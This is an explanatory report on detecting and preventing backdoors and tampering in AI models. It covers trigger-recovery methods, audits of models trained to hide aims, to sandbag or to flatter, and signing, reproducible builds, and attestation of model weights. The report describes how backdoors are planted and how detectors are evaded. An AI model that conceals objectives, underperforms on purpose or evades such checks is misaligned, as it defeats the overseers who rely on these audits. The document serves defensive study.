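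But testers can't count on this. Some of the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested were much less sensitive to partial triggers, and Souly and colleagues' models mostly didn't respond to phrases that resembled the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the intended trigger.

A method that doesn't find the exact trigger can still show an investigator where to concentrate the tests. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of one of Anthropic's backdoored models, whose trigger is a tag about deployment. The method's top-ranked phrases were about being deployed, although none of them set off the backdoor. For another model, whose trigger was made from lines of Shakespeare, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. On the model with the deployment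 tag, the Microsoft scanner reconstructed a working trigger almost identical to the original.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Someone without a trusted copy of a fine-tuned model may still have the original model it came from. Khilar wanted to know whether the differences between the two would reveal a trigger.

The test models answered questions about capital cities. Normally they gave the right answer even if the user suggested a wrong one, but when the trigger phrase appeared, they agreed with the user. Khilar subtracted the original weights from the new ones and calculated how strongly the changes in the early layers would react to each token in the vocabulary. If a model has learned to detect a certain word, the changes in its weights should react unusually strongly to that word.

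The raw ranking was nearly useless. Two harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model gave very similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same patterns regardless of what the model is trained to do. Khilar therefore measured how far each token stood out from its normal score in a handful of harmless versions. With that correction, the top-ranked word was part of the real trigger in all 14 backdoored models. Khilar devised the triggers for eight of these after finalizing the method, which makes the result more convincing.

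The method never runs the suspect model, which helps if running it might do harm. But both of the original models had fewer than 400 million weights, and the task was artificial. Related methods have not scaled well. Khilar cites a detector whose score for separating poisoned from clean models fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

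The method can also fail against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar built several attacks designed to evade it. The method withstood some of them, but it found none of the triggers in 16 models whose backdoors lay outside the layers it reads. It also failed on every model that had been trained to defeat it, and those backdoors worked as well as before. The makers of Stuxnet studied their target closely, so a defender should assume that a capable attacker will know the published tests.

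Researchers can also compare two models' internal activity as they process the same text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 2025 work by Minder and colleagues, who gave an AI agent data on how a model's internal activity differed before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only question the model. However, fine-tuning on one narrow subject may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that develops gradually over a long training.

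### Watching internal activity for a trigger

A model's internal activity can reveal a trigger even without an earlier version to compare it with. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple classifiers could predict from a backdoored model's internal activity whether it was about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that this type of method needs prompts that set off the backdoor, which defenders usually don't have.

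Two studies of harmless backdoors suggest that it is also easy to look for the wrong signal. In both, developers had trained models to switch from English to another language after a trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that a language classifier still labelled the internal activity as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French. A monitor checking those layers for French would have missed the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that detected the trigger. An alarm built on those features could work, but changing some of them had no useful effect on the behaviour, so switching them off would not disable the backdoor.

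### Audits for a hidden aim

Some hidden behaviours have no trigger phrase to recover. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Taylor and colleagues ran another exercise that year, in which investigators who could only send prompts and read answers could not identify models that deliberately underperformed.

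Such exercises need new people each time, because anyone who has already taken part knows the secret. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways and used two ways of training the models not to disclose it, which made 56 models. The agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours.

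The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs by chatting alone. With the best tool, which had a second AI model write the beginnings of many texts for the suspect model to continue, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the suspect model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, where no tool beat chatting alone by more than about two percentage points.

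Tools that examine a model's internals did worse than the best tools that only use its text. This seems to contradict Banerjee and Aarne, who consider tests of behaviour alone inadequate and expect access to the internals to reveal backdoors that such tests miss. But most of the 14 behaviours show up in ordinary conversation on the right subject, so the comparison is weak evidence about rare triggers. The agent also used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue plain text, it never tried this. A more capable investigator might get better results from both kinds of tool.

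The most backdoor-like behaviour was in models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from one company and treated everyone else normally. Chatting rarely uncovered this, and no internal tool helped. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked. The model produced users who said they worked for that company, and the agent followed this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The first step of the Microsoft scanner relies on the same weakness, that a model asked to write a user's message may reproduce what it saw in training.

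As in the contest with ladder logic, the investigator knew there was something to find. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often an auditor with ten guesses would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods rely on traces that backdoors happen to leave. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Khilar summarises the result and the work that followed.

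Imagine a test that receives all of a network's weights and reports either "backdoored" or "clean". The theorem concerns the difference between two probabilities:

P(the test reports "backdoored" for a backdoored network) − P(it reports "backdoored" for a clean one)

For every efficient test, this difference is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the problem's size as that size grows. An efficient test that flagged 30 per cent of the backdoored networks would also flag almost exactly 30 per cent of the clean ones. Recovering the trigger must be just as hard as detecting the backdoor, because anyone who recovered it could detect the backdoor by trying it.

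The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker constructs the weights directly, and does not merely slip examples into someone else's training data.
- The network has two layers and belongs to one of two simple families, in which the first layer's weights are random.
- Certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. For one family the problem is continuous learning with errors, and for the other it is sparse principal component analysis. Both involve finding a faint pattern in what looks like random data. Researchers believe that they are hard, but have not proved it.
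- The tester has no trusted copy. With one, a simple comparison would show that the weights had changed.

The theorem rules out a general method that finds every backdoor in every network by examining the weights. It does not show that anyone can plant an undetectable backdoor in today's language models, because they are outside these families. It also does not show that the backdoors people have actually planted are undetectable, and the Microsoft scanner found most of those it looked for.

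Choudhary and colleagues later obtained a similar guarantee for some pretrained image-recognition networks. Bogdanov and colleagues, also in later work, proved a stronger one for a class of deeper networks, where even a tester with unlimited computing power would fail to find the change.

Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison the data is in a weaker position, because they rely on ordinary training to teach the model to recognise the trigger. The poisoning will fail if the trigger is too hard to learn, and a tester with the weights can in principle reconstruct any trigger that training can teach. Khilar regards the 14 recovered triggers as a practical example of this argument, although they came from small models and an attacker who was not trying to evade the test.

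Kaneko's argument is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried about poisoned web pages, but less so for a company that downloads a finished model from a stranger, who may have set every weight in the file.

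## Hashes and signatures for model files, fine-tuned versions and compressed copies

A company that downloads a model from a stranger has to search it for traces of tampering. Checking whether anyone has altered a trusted publisher's files since their release is much easier. A hash reveals a change to any one of billions of weights, however rare the input that triggers the altered behavior.

### A signed list of files

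A large model usually comes as many files. The weights fill several of them, and others hold settings or the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments that the model processes. An attacker could leave the weights alone and replace one of the other files, so the publisher signs a manifest, which is a list of all the files and their hashes. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for such lists from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The check works like this:

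1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release.
2. The publisher puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list once.
3. The user downloads the files and the signed list, and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
4. Before loading the model, the user's computer hashes every file again and compares the results with the list.

Signing the whole list also lets users check that the files belong together. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could mix a genuine file from an old release with genuine files from a new one, and every signature would still be valid.

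In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a verifier of this kind that also rejects a release with missing or extra files. They tested it on a full checkpoint from Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, and it accepted the original. When they installed a backdoor that changed six tensors (named blocks of weights), the verifier rejected the checkpoint and flagged exactly those six. It worked without prompts or any guess about the trigger or payload.

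Anyone familiar with hashes would expect this result, so the test mainly shows that the software works on a real checkpoint of that size. It also shows why the list has to be complete. The backdoor did not change the large table of stored values that the model looks up as it runs, so a verifier that checked only that table would have passed the altered model.

Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier cannot catch a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, because every hash will match. It also cannot catch tampering by an intruder who controls the signing key or the computers that build the release. The check ends when the model loads, so detecting later changes in memory requires other methods.

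### Sigstore and short-lived certificates

A signing key that stays valid for years is worth stealing, as Stuxnet's use of Realtek's key showed. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, tries to avoid such keys.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign a model. The developer or the training system first proves its identity through an ordinary login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and users can still rely on that entry after the certificate expires.

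Someone who stole the key a day later could not sign anything with it, but an intruder who had taken over the developer's account could ask for a new certificate. Sigstore presents the log as a defence against this kind of abuse, including by a rogue insider, because the company would see a signing it had not authorised. Like a PLC's change log, the log helps only if someone checks it.

Users also have to know whose signature to expect. They name the signer when using Sigstore's tool, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under another identity. The OpenSSF format also permits self-signed certificates, which are useful only if the user got the certificate from the publisher through a trustworthy channel.

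*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software in April 2025. NVIDIA has since built signing into the publishing process for all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, but describes only an experiment there, with a prototype that automatically signed each model under the uploader's account during upload.

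Most authors would probably never sign their models if signing weren't automatic. However, if someone altered the file on the author's computer before the upload, the site would sign the altered version. Maruseac, who works on the project at Google, recommends signing a model when training ends and verifying it at every use. The case study gives no figure for how many users verify models.

### When the change is authorised

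Fine-tuning deliberately changes the weights, so the new checkpoint has a new hash. A mismatch with the original hash shows only that the model has changed, which was expected. The plant's engineers have a milder version of this problem when they revise a program, because they can read the rows that changed.

A partial safeguard is to test whether a model descends from the parent its publisher names. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a method that does this by comparing the two models' weights, without any training records. Unrelated models can share some patterns simply because both were trained, so the method separates those patterns from ones specific to a checkpoint. It could expose a false claim about a model's origin, but it could not rule out tampering, because a backdoored version of a trusted parent also descends from that parent.

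The publisher of a fine-tuned model can also sign a fuller record, which would contain:

- the hash of the parent model
- hashes of the training data
- the recipe, including the number of steps, the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the random seed and the software
- the hash of the finished checkpoint.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims to make such records tamper-proof. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as the data sources and hardware to the OpenSSF format. If someone discovered poisoned data in a public dataset, a company could use the records to look up which of its models had trained on that dataset.

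A signed training record can still be false. Suppose a company pays a cloud provider to fine-tune a model on 10,000 documents, and an intruder at the provider adds another 250. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, that many were enough to plant a backdoor. The provider, unaware of the intrusion, signs a record that lists only the 10,000. Every hash in the record is correct, but the checkpoint was also trained on documents the record omits. Somebody has to repeat at least part of the training to discover this.

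### Repeating a training run

One way to check a fine-tuned model is to repeat the fine-tuning from the same parent model, with the same recipe and data, and compare the hashes of the two results. With ordinary software the hashes often differ, even if everyone is honest, because computers round their results and the order of the calculations affects the rounding.

A computer that keeps three significant figures can get different totals for 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004, depending on the order in which it adds them. If it starts with 1.00, the sum rounds back to 1.00 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts and add them in an order that depends on the hardware. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, and each step starts from the results of the one before.

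In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) made training reproducible bit for bit by fixing the order of every sum and how each result is rounded. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights this way and published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA card or an Apple computer and should get the same bits. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so the researchers want many people to check different steps.

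This is the strongest evidence of its kind, but training took 29.5 days on 48 high-end processors, about five times as long as with standard software. The researchers therefore used far less text than the makers of a comparable open model, and their model scores lower on benchmarks. Replaying the complete training run would expose undisclosed training data, but it would not reveal a poisoned document in the published dataset, because the replay would use that document too.

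A customer who only wants to audit a provider can check a sample of the training steps. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the provider saves a full checkpoint every few steps and commits to all its records by handing over a final hash. The auditor waits for this hash before drawing steps at random, because a provider who knew the chosen steps in advance could be honest in those and cheat in the rest. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step and compares the result bit for bit. *SciCheck* (2026) proposes drawing the sample using a number that does not yet exist when the trainer commits, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain.

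Xia and colleagues planted three faults in a 100-step run on a model with 7 billion weights: two false entries in the records and one skipped update. The random audit chose ten steps, passed seven and caught a false entry on the eighth. It stopped there, so it never reached the skipped update, but separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both. The method depends on repeating steps exactly. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly, but the auditor needed the same type of processor and the same software as the provider.

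By the researchers' formula, ten random checks in a run of 200 steps have only a 5 per cent chance of selecting a bad step if there is one, and a 23 per cent chance of selecting at least one if there are five. The researchers tried to improve these odds by checking steps with unusual records more often. This cut the time for an equally reliable audit by half or more when the fault was a wrong learning rate, but lengthened it by 38 per cent when the fault was skipped updates, because those steps did not look unusual. A deliberate attacker would presumably also try to make the altered steps look ordinary.

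Other schemes make different compromises. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) design for customers who cannot see the provider's weights, so protected hardware at the provider repeats small blocks of the calculation and reports the result. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) compute a quick fingerprint of the weights at each training step, record it in a signed chain, and repeat a step only occasionally.

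| Scheme | Size of models tested | Cost to the trainer | What the customer must accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 13 to 50 per cent more time | The auditor needs matching equipment and sees the data and weights |
| Jin and colleagues | 8 and 14 billion | 11 to 36 per cent more time | Small numerical differences count as a match |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 19 per cent more time | The trainer must be unable to forge the output of a program on the trainer's own machine |
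| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion | About five times the time | The data and checkpoints are public |

The times in the table don't account for storage. For the larger of their two language models, Jin and colleagues had to keep between 179 and 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples.

Checks sometimes have to allow small differences, since honest replays on different hardware can disagree slightly, as *OVIG* (2026) points out. Xia and colleagues warn that an attacker could make a small change within the tolerance at each step and let the changes add up.

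*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that can show a customer that a checkpoint came from a given parent, dataset and recipe, without repeating the training or disclosing the data. Such proofs would be ideal if they required less computation. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove a 13-billion-weight model's calculation of a single word fragment, and training involves far more calculation than that.

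Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, give a more modest proof that a model differs from its trusted parent only within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of changed weights. They tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The proof would stop a provider from substituting a different model, but a backdoor may need only a small change. The one that Fogel and colleagues installed changed just six tensors.

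### Compressed copies

Many people download a quantized copy of a model instead of the file that the developer signed. The copy fits on their own computer and usually comes from a third party. Comparing its hash with the original's can't show whether it was made from the signed file. Rockwell's controllers had a similar gap between the readable program and the compiled code.

The third party can sign the copy, but that only shows who made it. Someone who adds a backdoor during quantization can sign the result just as validly. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, therefore asked whether an outsider could quantize the original again and get the same file. The rebuilder would need five things:

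| Input | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Weights | The original model at full precision |
| Recipe | The number of bits and the storage format for each tensor |
| Calibration data | Statistics on which weights matter most, gathered by running the model on sample text |
| Other components | The tokenizer, the template for conversations and descriptive details |
| Build environment | The version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it, the type of processor and the rounding settings |

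The last row is surprising. A quantizing program stores weights in small blocks, each with its own scale, and each weight is roughly its block's scale times a small whole number. To choose the scale, the program does many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors round after the multiplication and again after the addition, and others round only at the end.

With three significant figures, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 if the product is rounded before the subtraction and 0.0088 if only the final result is rounded. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference like that determines which one is chosen, and the numbers throughout the block may change. Liu and Tsai quantized the same model with the same version of the program on two computers. Each computer produced identical files every time, but the two computers' files differed for three of the four formats tested.

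### None of 198, and seven of eight

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on the website Hugging Face in August 2026. GGUF is a popular format for quantized models. Two repositories contained no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild its file exactly.

The result is less bad than it sounds, because GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its own. The researchers also searched publishers' descriptions of their models. Nineteen named the version of the quantizing program, but none gave the compiler, processor type or rounding setting used to build it. By a generous count, 148 of the 198 cases had the weights and calibration data available and lacked only a record of the environment and version.

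To test whether the missing details were the obstacle, the researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. Using only what the publisher had disclosed in the description and supporting files, they could rebuild one. They then added the rounding setting and the exact recipe. A label such as "Q4_K_M" indicates that most weights have about four bits, but the recipe also specifies which tensors the publisher stored more precisely. With both additions, they rebuilt the weights of seven of the eight files bit for bit on a computer with an ordinary PC processor.

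On a computer with an ARM processor, they reproduced five of the eight files. The two extra failures were harmless because the files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros, and the numbers were equal. None of the six set-ups they tried reproduced the eighth file. An older version of the program had made it, and that version's output depended on the exact instructions available on the publisher's processor.

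All four repositories belong to one publisher, who discloses more than most, so the result of seven out of eight can't be generalized to other GGUF files. The trial shows that the files were reproducible in principle and that a few short entries in each file's description would have been enough to reproduce them.

The calibration data are a harder problem. The publisher of one model had linked to the sample text, so Liu and Tsai recalculated the statistics from it. None of the 186 sets of values exactly matched the originals. They typically differed by only about 0.005 per cent, but quantizing with the new statistics changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the calibration file itself and should include its hash in the signed manifest.

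### Rebuilding as a public check

Programmers have already solved much of this problem for ordinary software with reproducible builds, which let outsiders confirm that a program they download matches its published source code. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, continuously tests this by building its packages twice under deliberately different conditions. More than 96 per cent of the packages in one release come out identical, and it took about a decade to get that far.

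Part of the work was removing irrelevant differences such as dates and folder names, but that is not enough for quantization, where the differences are in the weights. Liu and Tsai found that one compiler setting made each of the four formats come out identical on both of their computers. The setting's effect on the model's accuracy at predicting text was too small to distinguish from zero. A proposal to make it the default in llama.cpp, the program behind most of these files, was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

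They suggest that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of all five inputs. Independent volunteers would then rebuild the file and post the result in a public log, where users could look it up without rebuilding the file themselves. One honest volunteer could expose a file that did not match. This seems the most practical proposal for quantized models, and the main obstacle is persuading publishers to record a few more details.

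Even a perfect rebuild shows only that the copy follows from its inputs. In 2025 Egashira and colleagues demonstrated models that behave well at full precision but maliciously once quantized. Nobody tampers with the quantization step in that case, so every rebuild matches. Tests for harmful behaviour should therefore cover the quantized copy as well as the original.

### Why an approximate match is weaker

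If exact rebuilding fails, an inspector could check whether two files are close enough. Liu and Tsai tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Changing the rounding setting altered about 0.2 per cent of the weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Randomly tampering with the stored numbers made changes roughly 20 times as large, so the two looked different.

However, a checker who doesn't know how the publisher built the file must tolerate the differences that any plausible computer might produce. With the tolerance set for the five pairs of environments used, about two million random alterations could pass unnoticed. The number fell to about 200,000 if the checker knew the pair of environments.

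An attacker would also choose weight changes deliberately. Liu and Tsai made a targeted change small enough to pass all three of their statistical tests, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second attempt, on another prompt, also worked, but a third did not. If the original file could be rebuilt exactly, any of these changes would have made the altered file's hash differ from the rebuilt file's.

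### The arithmetic of spot-checks

Rebuilding a whole file takes time, so it is tempting to rebuild a random sample of it. Suppose a file has a million units and an attacker has altered 100 of them. As with random prompts and a rare trigger, the probability that n checks all miss is about 0.9999<sup>n</sup>, and for a 95 per cent chance of a hit it has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

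That is 3 per cent of the file, which sounds manageable. But the attacker decides how many units to alter.

| Altered units in a million | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of a hit | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 0.03 per cent |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| 100 | 30,000 | 3 per cent |
| 10 | 259,000 | 26 per cent |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95 per cent |

Real files are larger. Liu and Tsai calculate that a model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million units, so finding one of 100 altered units would take around 810,000 checks. The checker would also need the original weights for each unit checked. If the developer published only one hash per file, the checker would have to download about 14 gigabytes to confirm that those weights are genuine, and rebuilding everything would then be just as reasonable.

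The same arithmetic applies to spot-checks of training runs. They work well against a provider who skips a large share of the steps to save money, but badly against an intruder who replaces the weights once, between two steps, because only one step in the run is then wrong.

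## Checking the model that is actually running

Stuxnet edited a PLC's program listing before it reached the engineer, and fast16 altered a program in memory while leaving its file intact. The reliability of any check on a running AI model therefore depends on which component reports the result and whether an intruder could have altered that component too.

How someone can check a running model depends on their access to the machines it runs on. A company that runs a model on its own machines can inspect the machines' memory. A developer whose model runs in somebody else's data centre has to rely on evidence that those machines send. A customer who types questions into a website sees only the replies.

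### Changes after loading

A signed manifest lets a server check every model file before loading it. The server then copies the weights into memory and may keep them there for weeks. The processor reads nearly all of them again for each new token, and the check at loading doesn't cover those later reads. If a weight in memory changes an hour after loading, the file on disk still has the right hash, but every later answer comes from an altered model. Restarting the server would reload the good weights, which removes the change and probably the evidence of it.

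The simplest remedy is to keep hashing the weights in memory. *Sentry* (2025) does this on the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. It can either copy all the layers into one block of memory and hash them together, which takes extra space, or hash each layer separately and combine the results. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), which studies memory faults, recommends the same defence for the intermediate results that a model stores while it works. They are hashed again at each reuse, and any whose hashes have changed are discarded.

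Checking a whole model takes time, so *AttestLLM* (2025), which is for models that run on the user's own device, tests a few layers at a time. A protected part of the processor chooses the layers at random. It resets the device if a layer fails the test, and stops the model if no reply arrives before its own timer runs out.

Suppose such a check covers 4 of a model's 32 layers every hour, and one layer has changed. Each check has a one in eight chance of including that layer, so it takes 23 checks, or almost a day, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the change. Hashing all the layers every hour would find it at the next check. But neither method would detect a change that someone reversed before the next check.

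### Checking the data at every read

Message authentication closes that gap. A message authentication code is a short tag that a chip computes from a block of data and a secret key. The chip stores the tag with the block in memory, then recomputes it and compares the two tags whenever it reads the block back. An intruder who can write to memory could replace both a block and an ordinary hash stored beside it, but cannot compute a valid tag without the key. The tag must also depend on the block's position and version, or an old block with its old tag would still pass.

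Block size is a compromise. Larger blocks need fewer tags, so the chip has less to fetch along with the data, but it has to wait for a whole block to arrive before it can check any of it.

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the extra traffic by storing checks inside the weights. The last bit of a quantized weight often matters little, so the method stores the checks in the last bits where changes do the least harm and adjusts other weights to compensate. The 4-bit models tested became less than 0.4 per cent worse, on average, on a standard measure of text prediction.

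In one simulated configuration, where a chip read all half a billion weights of a model at 4 bytes per clock cycle, SILK added 0.41 per cent to the execution time. A conventional scheme with separate tags added 1.95 per cent, or 1.19 per cent with larger blocks. SILK's circuits and buffers took up about 25 per cent of the area of a small AI chip. The simulations don't show how much overhead SILK would add on a data-centre processor, which reads memory far faster.

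SILK lets the chip start calculating with data that have passed an early check, but keeps the results on the chip until the full check is complete. In the simulated tampering tests, no altered weight led to any output. Qi and colleagues exclude physical attacks and models that were already malicious when authorised.

### Why encrypted weights can still change

It may seem that encrypting the weights in memory would be enough, because an intruder who can't read them can't make sensible changes. But a common form of encryption combines each bit of data with a bit from a secret stream, giving 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. Decryption repeats the operation. Here is what happens to a 4-bit weight if one stored bit changes:

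| | Bits | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0110 | 6 |
| Secret stream | 1011 | |
| Encrypted weight in memory | 1101 | |
| The same with its first bit changed | 0101 | |
| Weight after decryption | 1110 | 14 |

The model now uses 14 instead of 6, and decryption does not reveal the change because any four bits decrypt to a valid weight. An intruder could change the weight without knowing its original value.

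*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a chip for small devices that uses this form of encryption to keep the weights secret. Naskar estimates that the chip would still achieve 98.4 per cent of the memory's maximum speed, but calls the missing integrity check "a security-critical gap" and the most important problem to solve before anyone uses the design. Naskar suggests adding authentication tags and a hash tree, which hashes the data in small groups, then hashes those hashes together, and so on until only one is left. The chip then has to protect only that last hash. Naskar has not yet worked out the details or the effect on speed.

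In all these designs, the chip does the checking, beneath the software that serves the model, which is a sensible place for it. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model while remaining invisible to the usual security controls.

### Attestation from somebody else's machine

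A developer whose model runs in another company's data centre can't inspect the chip. Attestation gives the developer a signed statement from it. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, explains how this can cover a model's weights:

1. When the host starts a protected virtual machine, the processor hashes the software in its initial memory. The machine also keeps a log of hashes of the programs it opens later.
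2. The program that serves the model hashes the weights as it loads them, and adds this hash to the evidence.
3. The processor signs the evidence with a key tied to the chip.
4. The developer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

The hash of the weights is only as reliable as the program that computed it. The developer can trust that program if its source code is public and its hash matches. The developer also has to trust the chip maker and the hardware that separates the protected machine from the rest of the computer.

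A match proves, in Imamura's words, that "something with this digest is running". That is enough for developers, who know the hash of their own weights, but a customer of a closed model cannot compute the expected hash and has to trust the developer. Imamura therefore proposes also running audits inside protected hardware, which would sign a certificate linking the hash to a result, such as a model's score on a test of resistance to malicious prompts. The prototype only scans a Python script for security problems. Developers could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so customers would have to specify which audits they require.

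Attestation adds fairly little overhead because ordinary software can run in the protected machine almost unchanged. The main overhead comes from encrypting the memory and producing the signed statements, and it doesn't grow with the program's complexity as the work of producing a mathematical proof does. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) saves more time by hashing the weights once at startup and reusing that hash for every later answer. This is another check at loading, so it relies on the hardware to keep the weights unchanged afterwards.

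GPUs without such protection can still take part. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) describes a design in which an ordinary GPU does the heavy calculation and a protected processor verifies the results before using them.

### Attestation in use

Companies mostly sell attested AI services to protect privacy, but the attestation also identifies the software that is running. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes one example, an optional service for sol pbc's journal app. If a user's computer is too small to run the app's AI model, the app can send work to the same model on a machine in Microsoft's cloud. It first checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a fresh statement of what software the machine started, and NVIDIA's evidence about the GPU, and it sends nothing if any check fails.

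The app's public source code contains the expected values, so the company can't make the app accept different software without visibly releasing a new version. This makes the public code a good source for the trusted copy, although somebody still has to read the new version.

Larger companies are moving in the same direction. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the AI company Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves its models in Model Vault, so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't leak data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, and lists Phala, NEAR AI and Venice among the smaller providers that use protected hardware.

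Standards are at an earlier stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal from the company OPAQUE, which used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips in its public demonstration.

### How attestation has failed

An attacker who steals a chip's signing key can forge the statements the chip signs. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack named TEE.fail could extract such keys from current protected hardware. The equipment costs under a thousand dollars, according to Imamura. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Intel (2025) replied that its technology still does not protect against physical attacks of this type.

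That exclusion matters here because the attestation is meant to establish whether the host is honest, and the host has physical access to the machine. Imamura recommends using hardware that belongs to a neutral party with no reason to cheat, such as a large cloud company with tightly controlled buildings. This seems reasonable, but the developer must then trust the cloud company as well as the chip.

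Two failures in November 2026 required no stolen key. Miller reports that a breached server at Phala had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended and the attestation correctly identified the published software, but an attacker exploited a flaw in that serving software to run malicious code inside the protected machine.

Volunteers had been reading NEAR AI's software for months and had noted in August that part of it lacked a password, but they missed the flaws the attacker used. Miller found only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software behind these services. Publishing the code makes an audit possible but doesn't ensure that anyone competent does one.

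### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptography offers another way to check a hosted model, without relying on a chip maker's key. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model, a short value that, like a hash, fits only one set of weights. With each answer, it sends a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights.

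*NanoZK* (2026) constructs such proofs layer by layer. Under its trust model, the user must still trust the provider with the prompt, which the provider can see, but doesn't have to trust the provider about which model ran or what it answered. That guarantee depends on the mathematics of the proof and on the hash function behind the commitment. The user also needs to know that the commitment belongs to the right model. The model's owner can check this directly, but everyone else has to get the commitment value from the owner.

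The main obstacle has been speed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a 2024 system would take about 18 days to prove that a model with 13 billion weights produced a 2,000-token answer. Such figures may soon be out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which uses zkSNARKs, a type of zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could be used in consumer products and internal security, and to help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

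*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the overhead by proving less. The provider commits to the intermediate results from the model's layers. When the client asks about selected layers, the provider answers with short proofs that the client can check without a GPU. On Llama 2, this added 0.97 per cent to the provider's time and 0.12 per cent for the client's checks.

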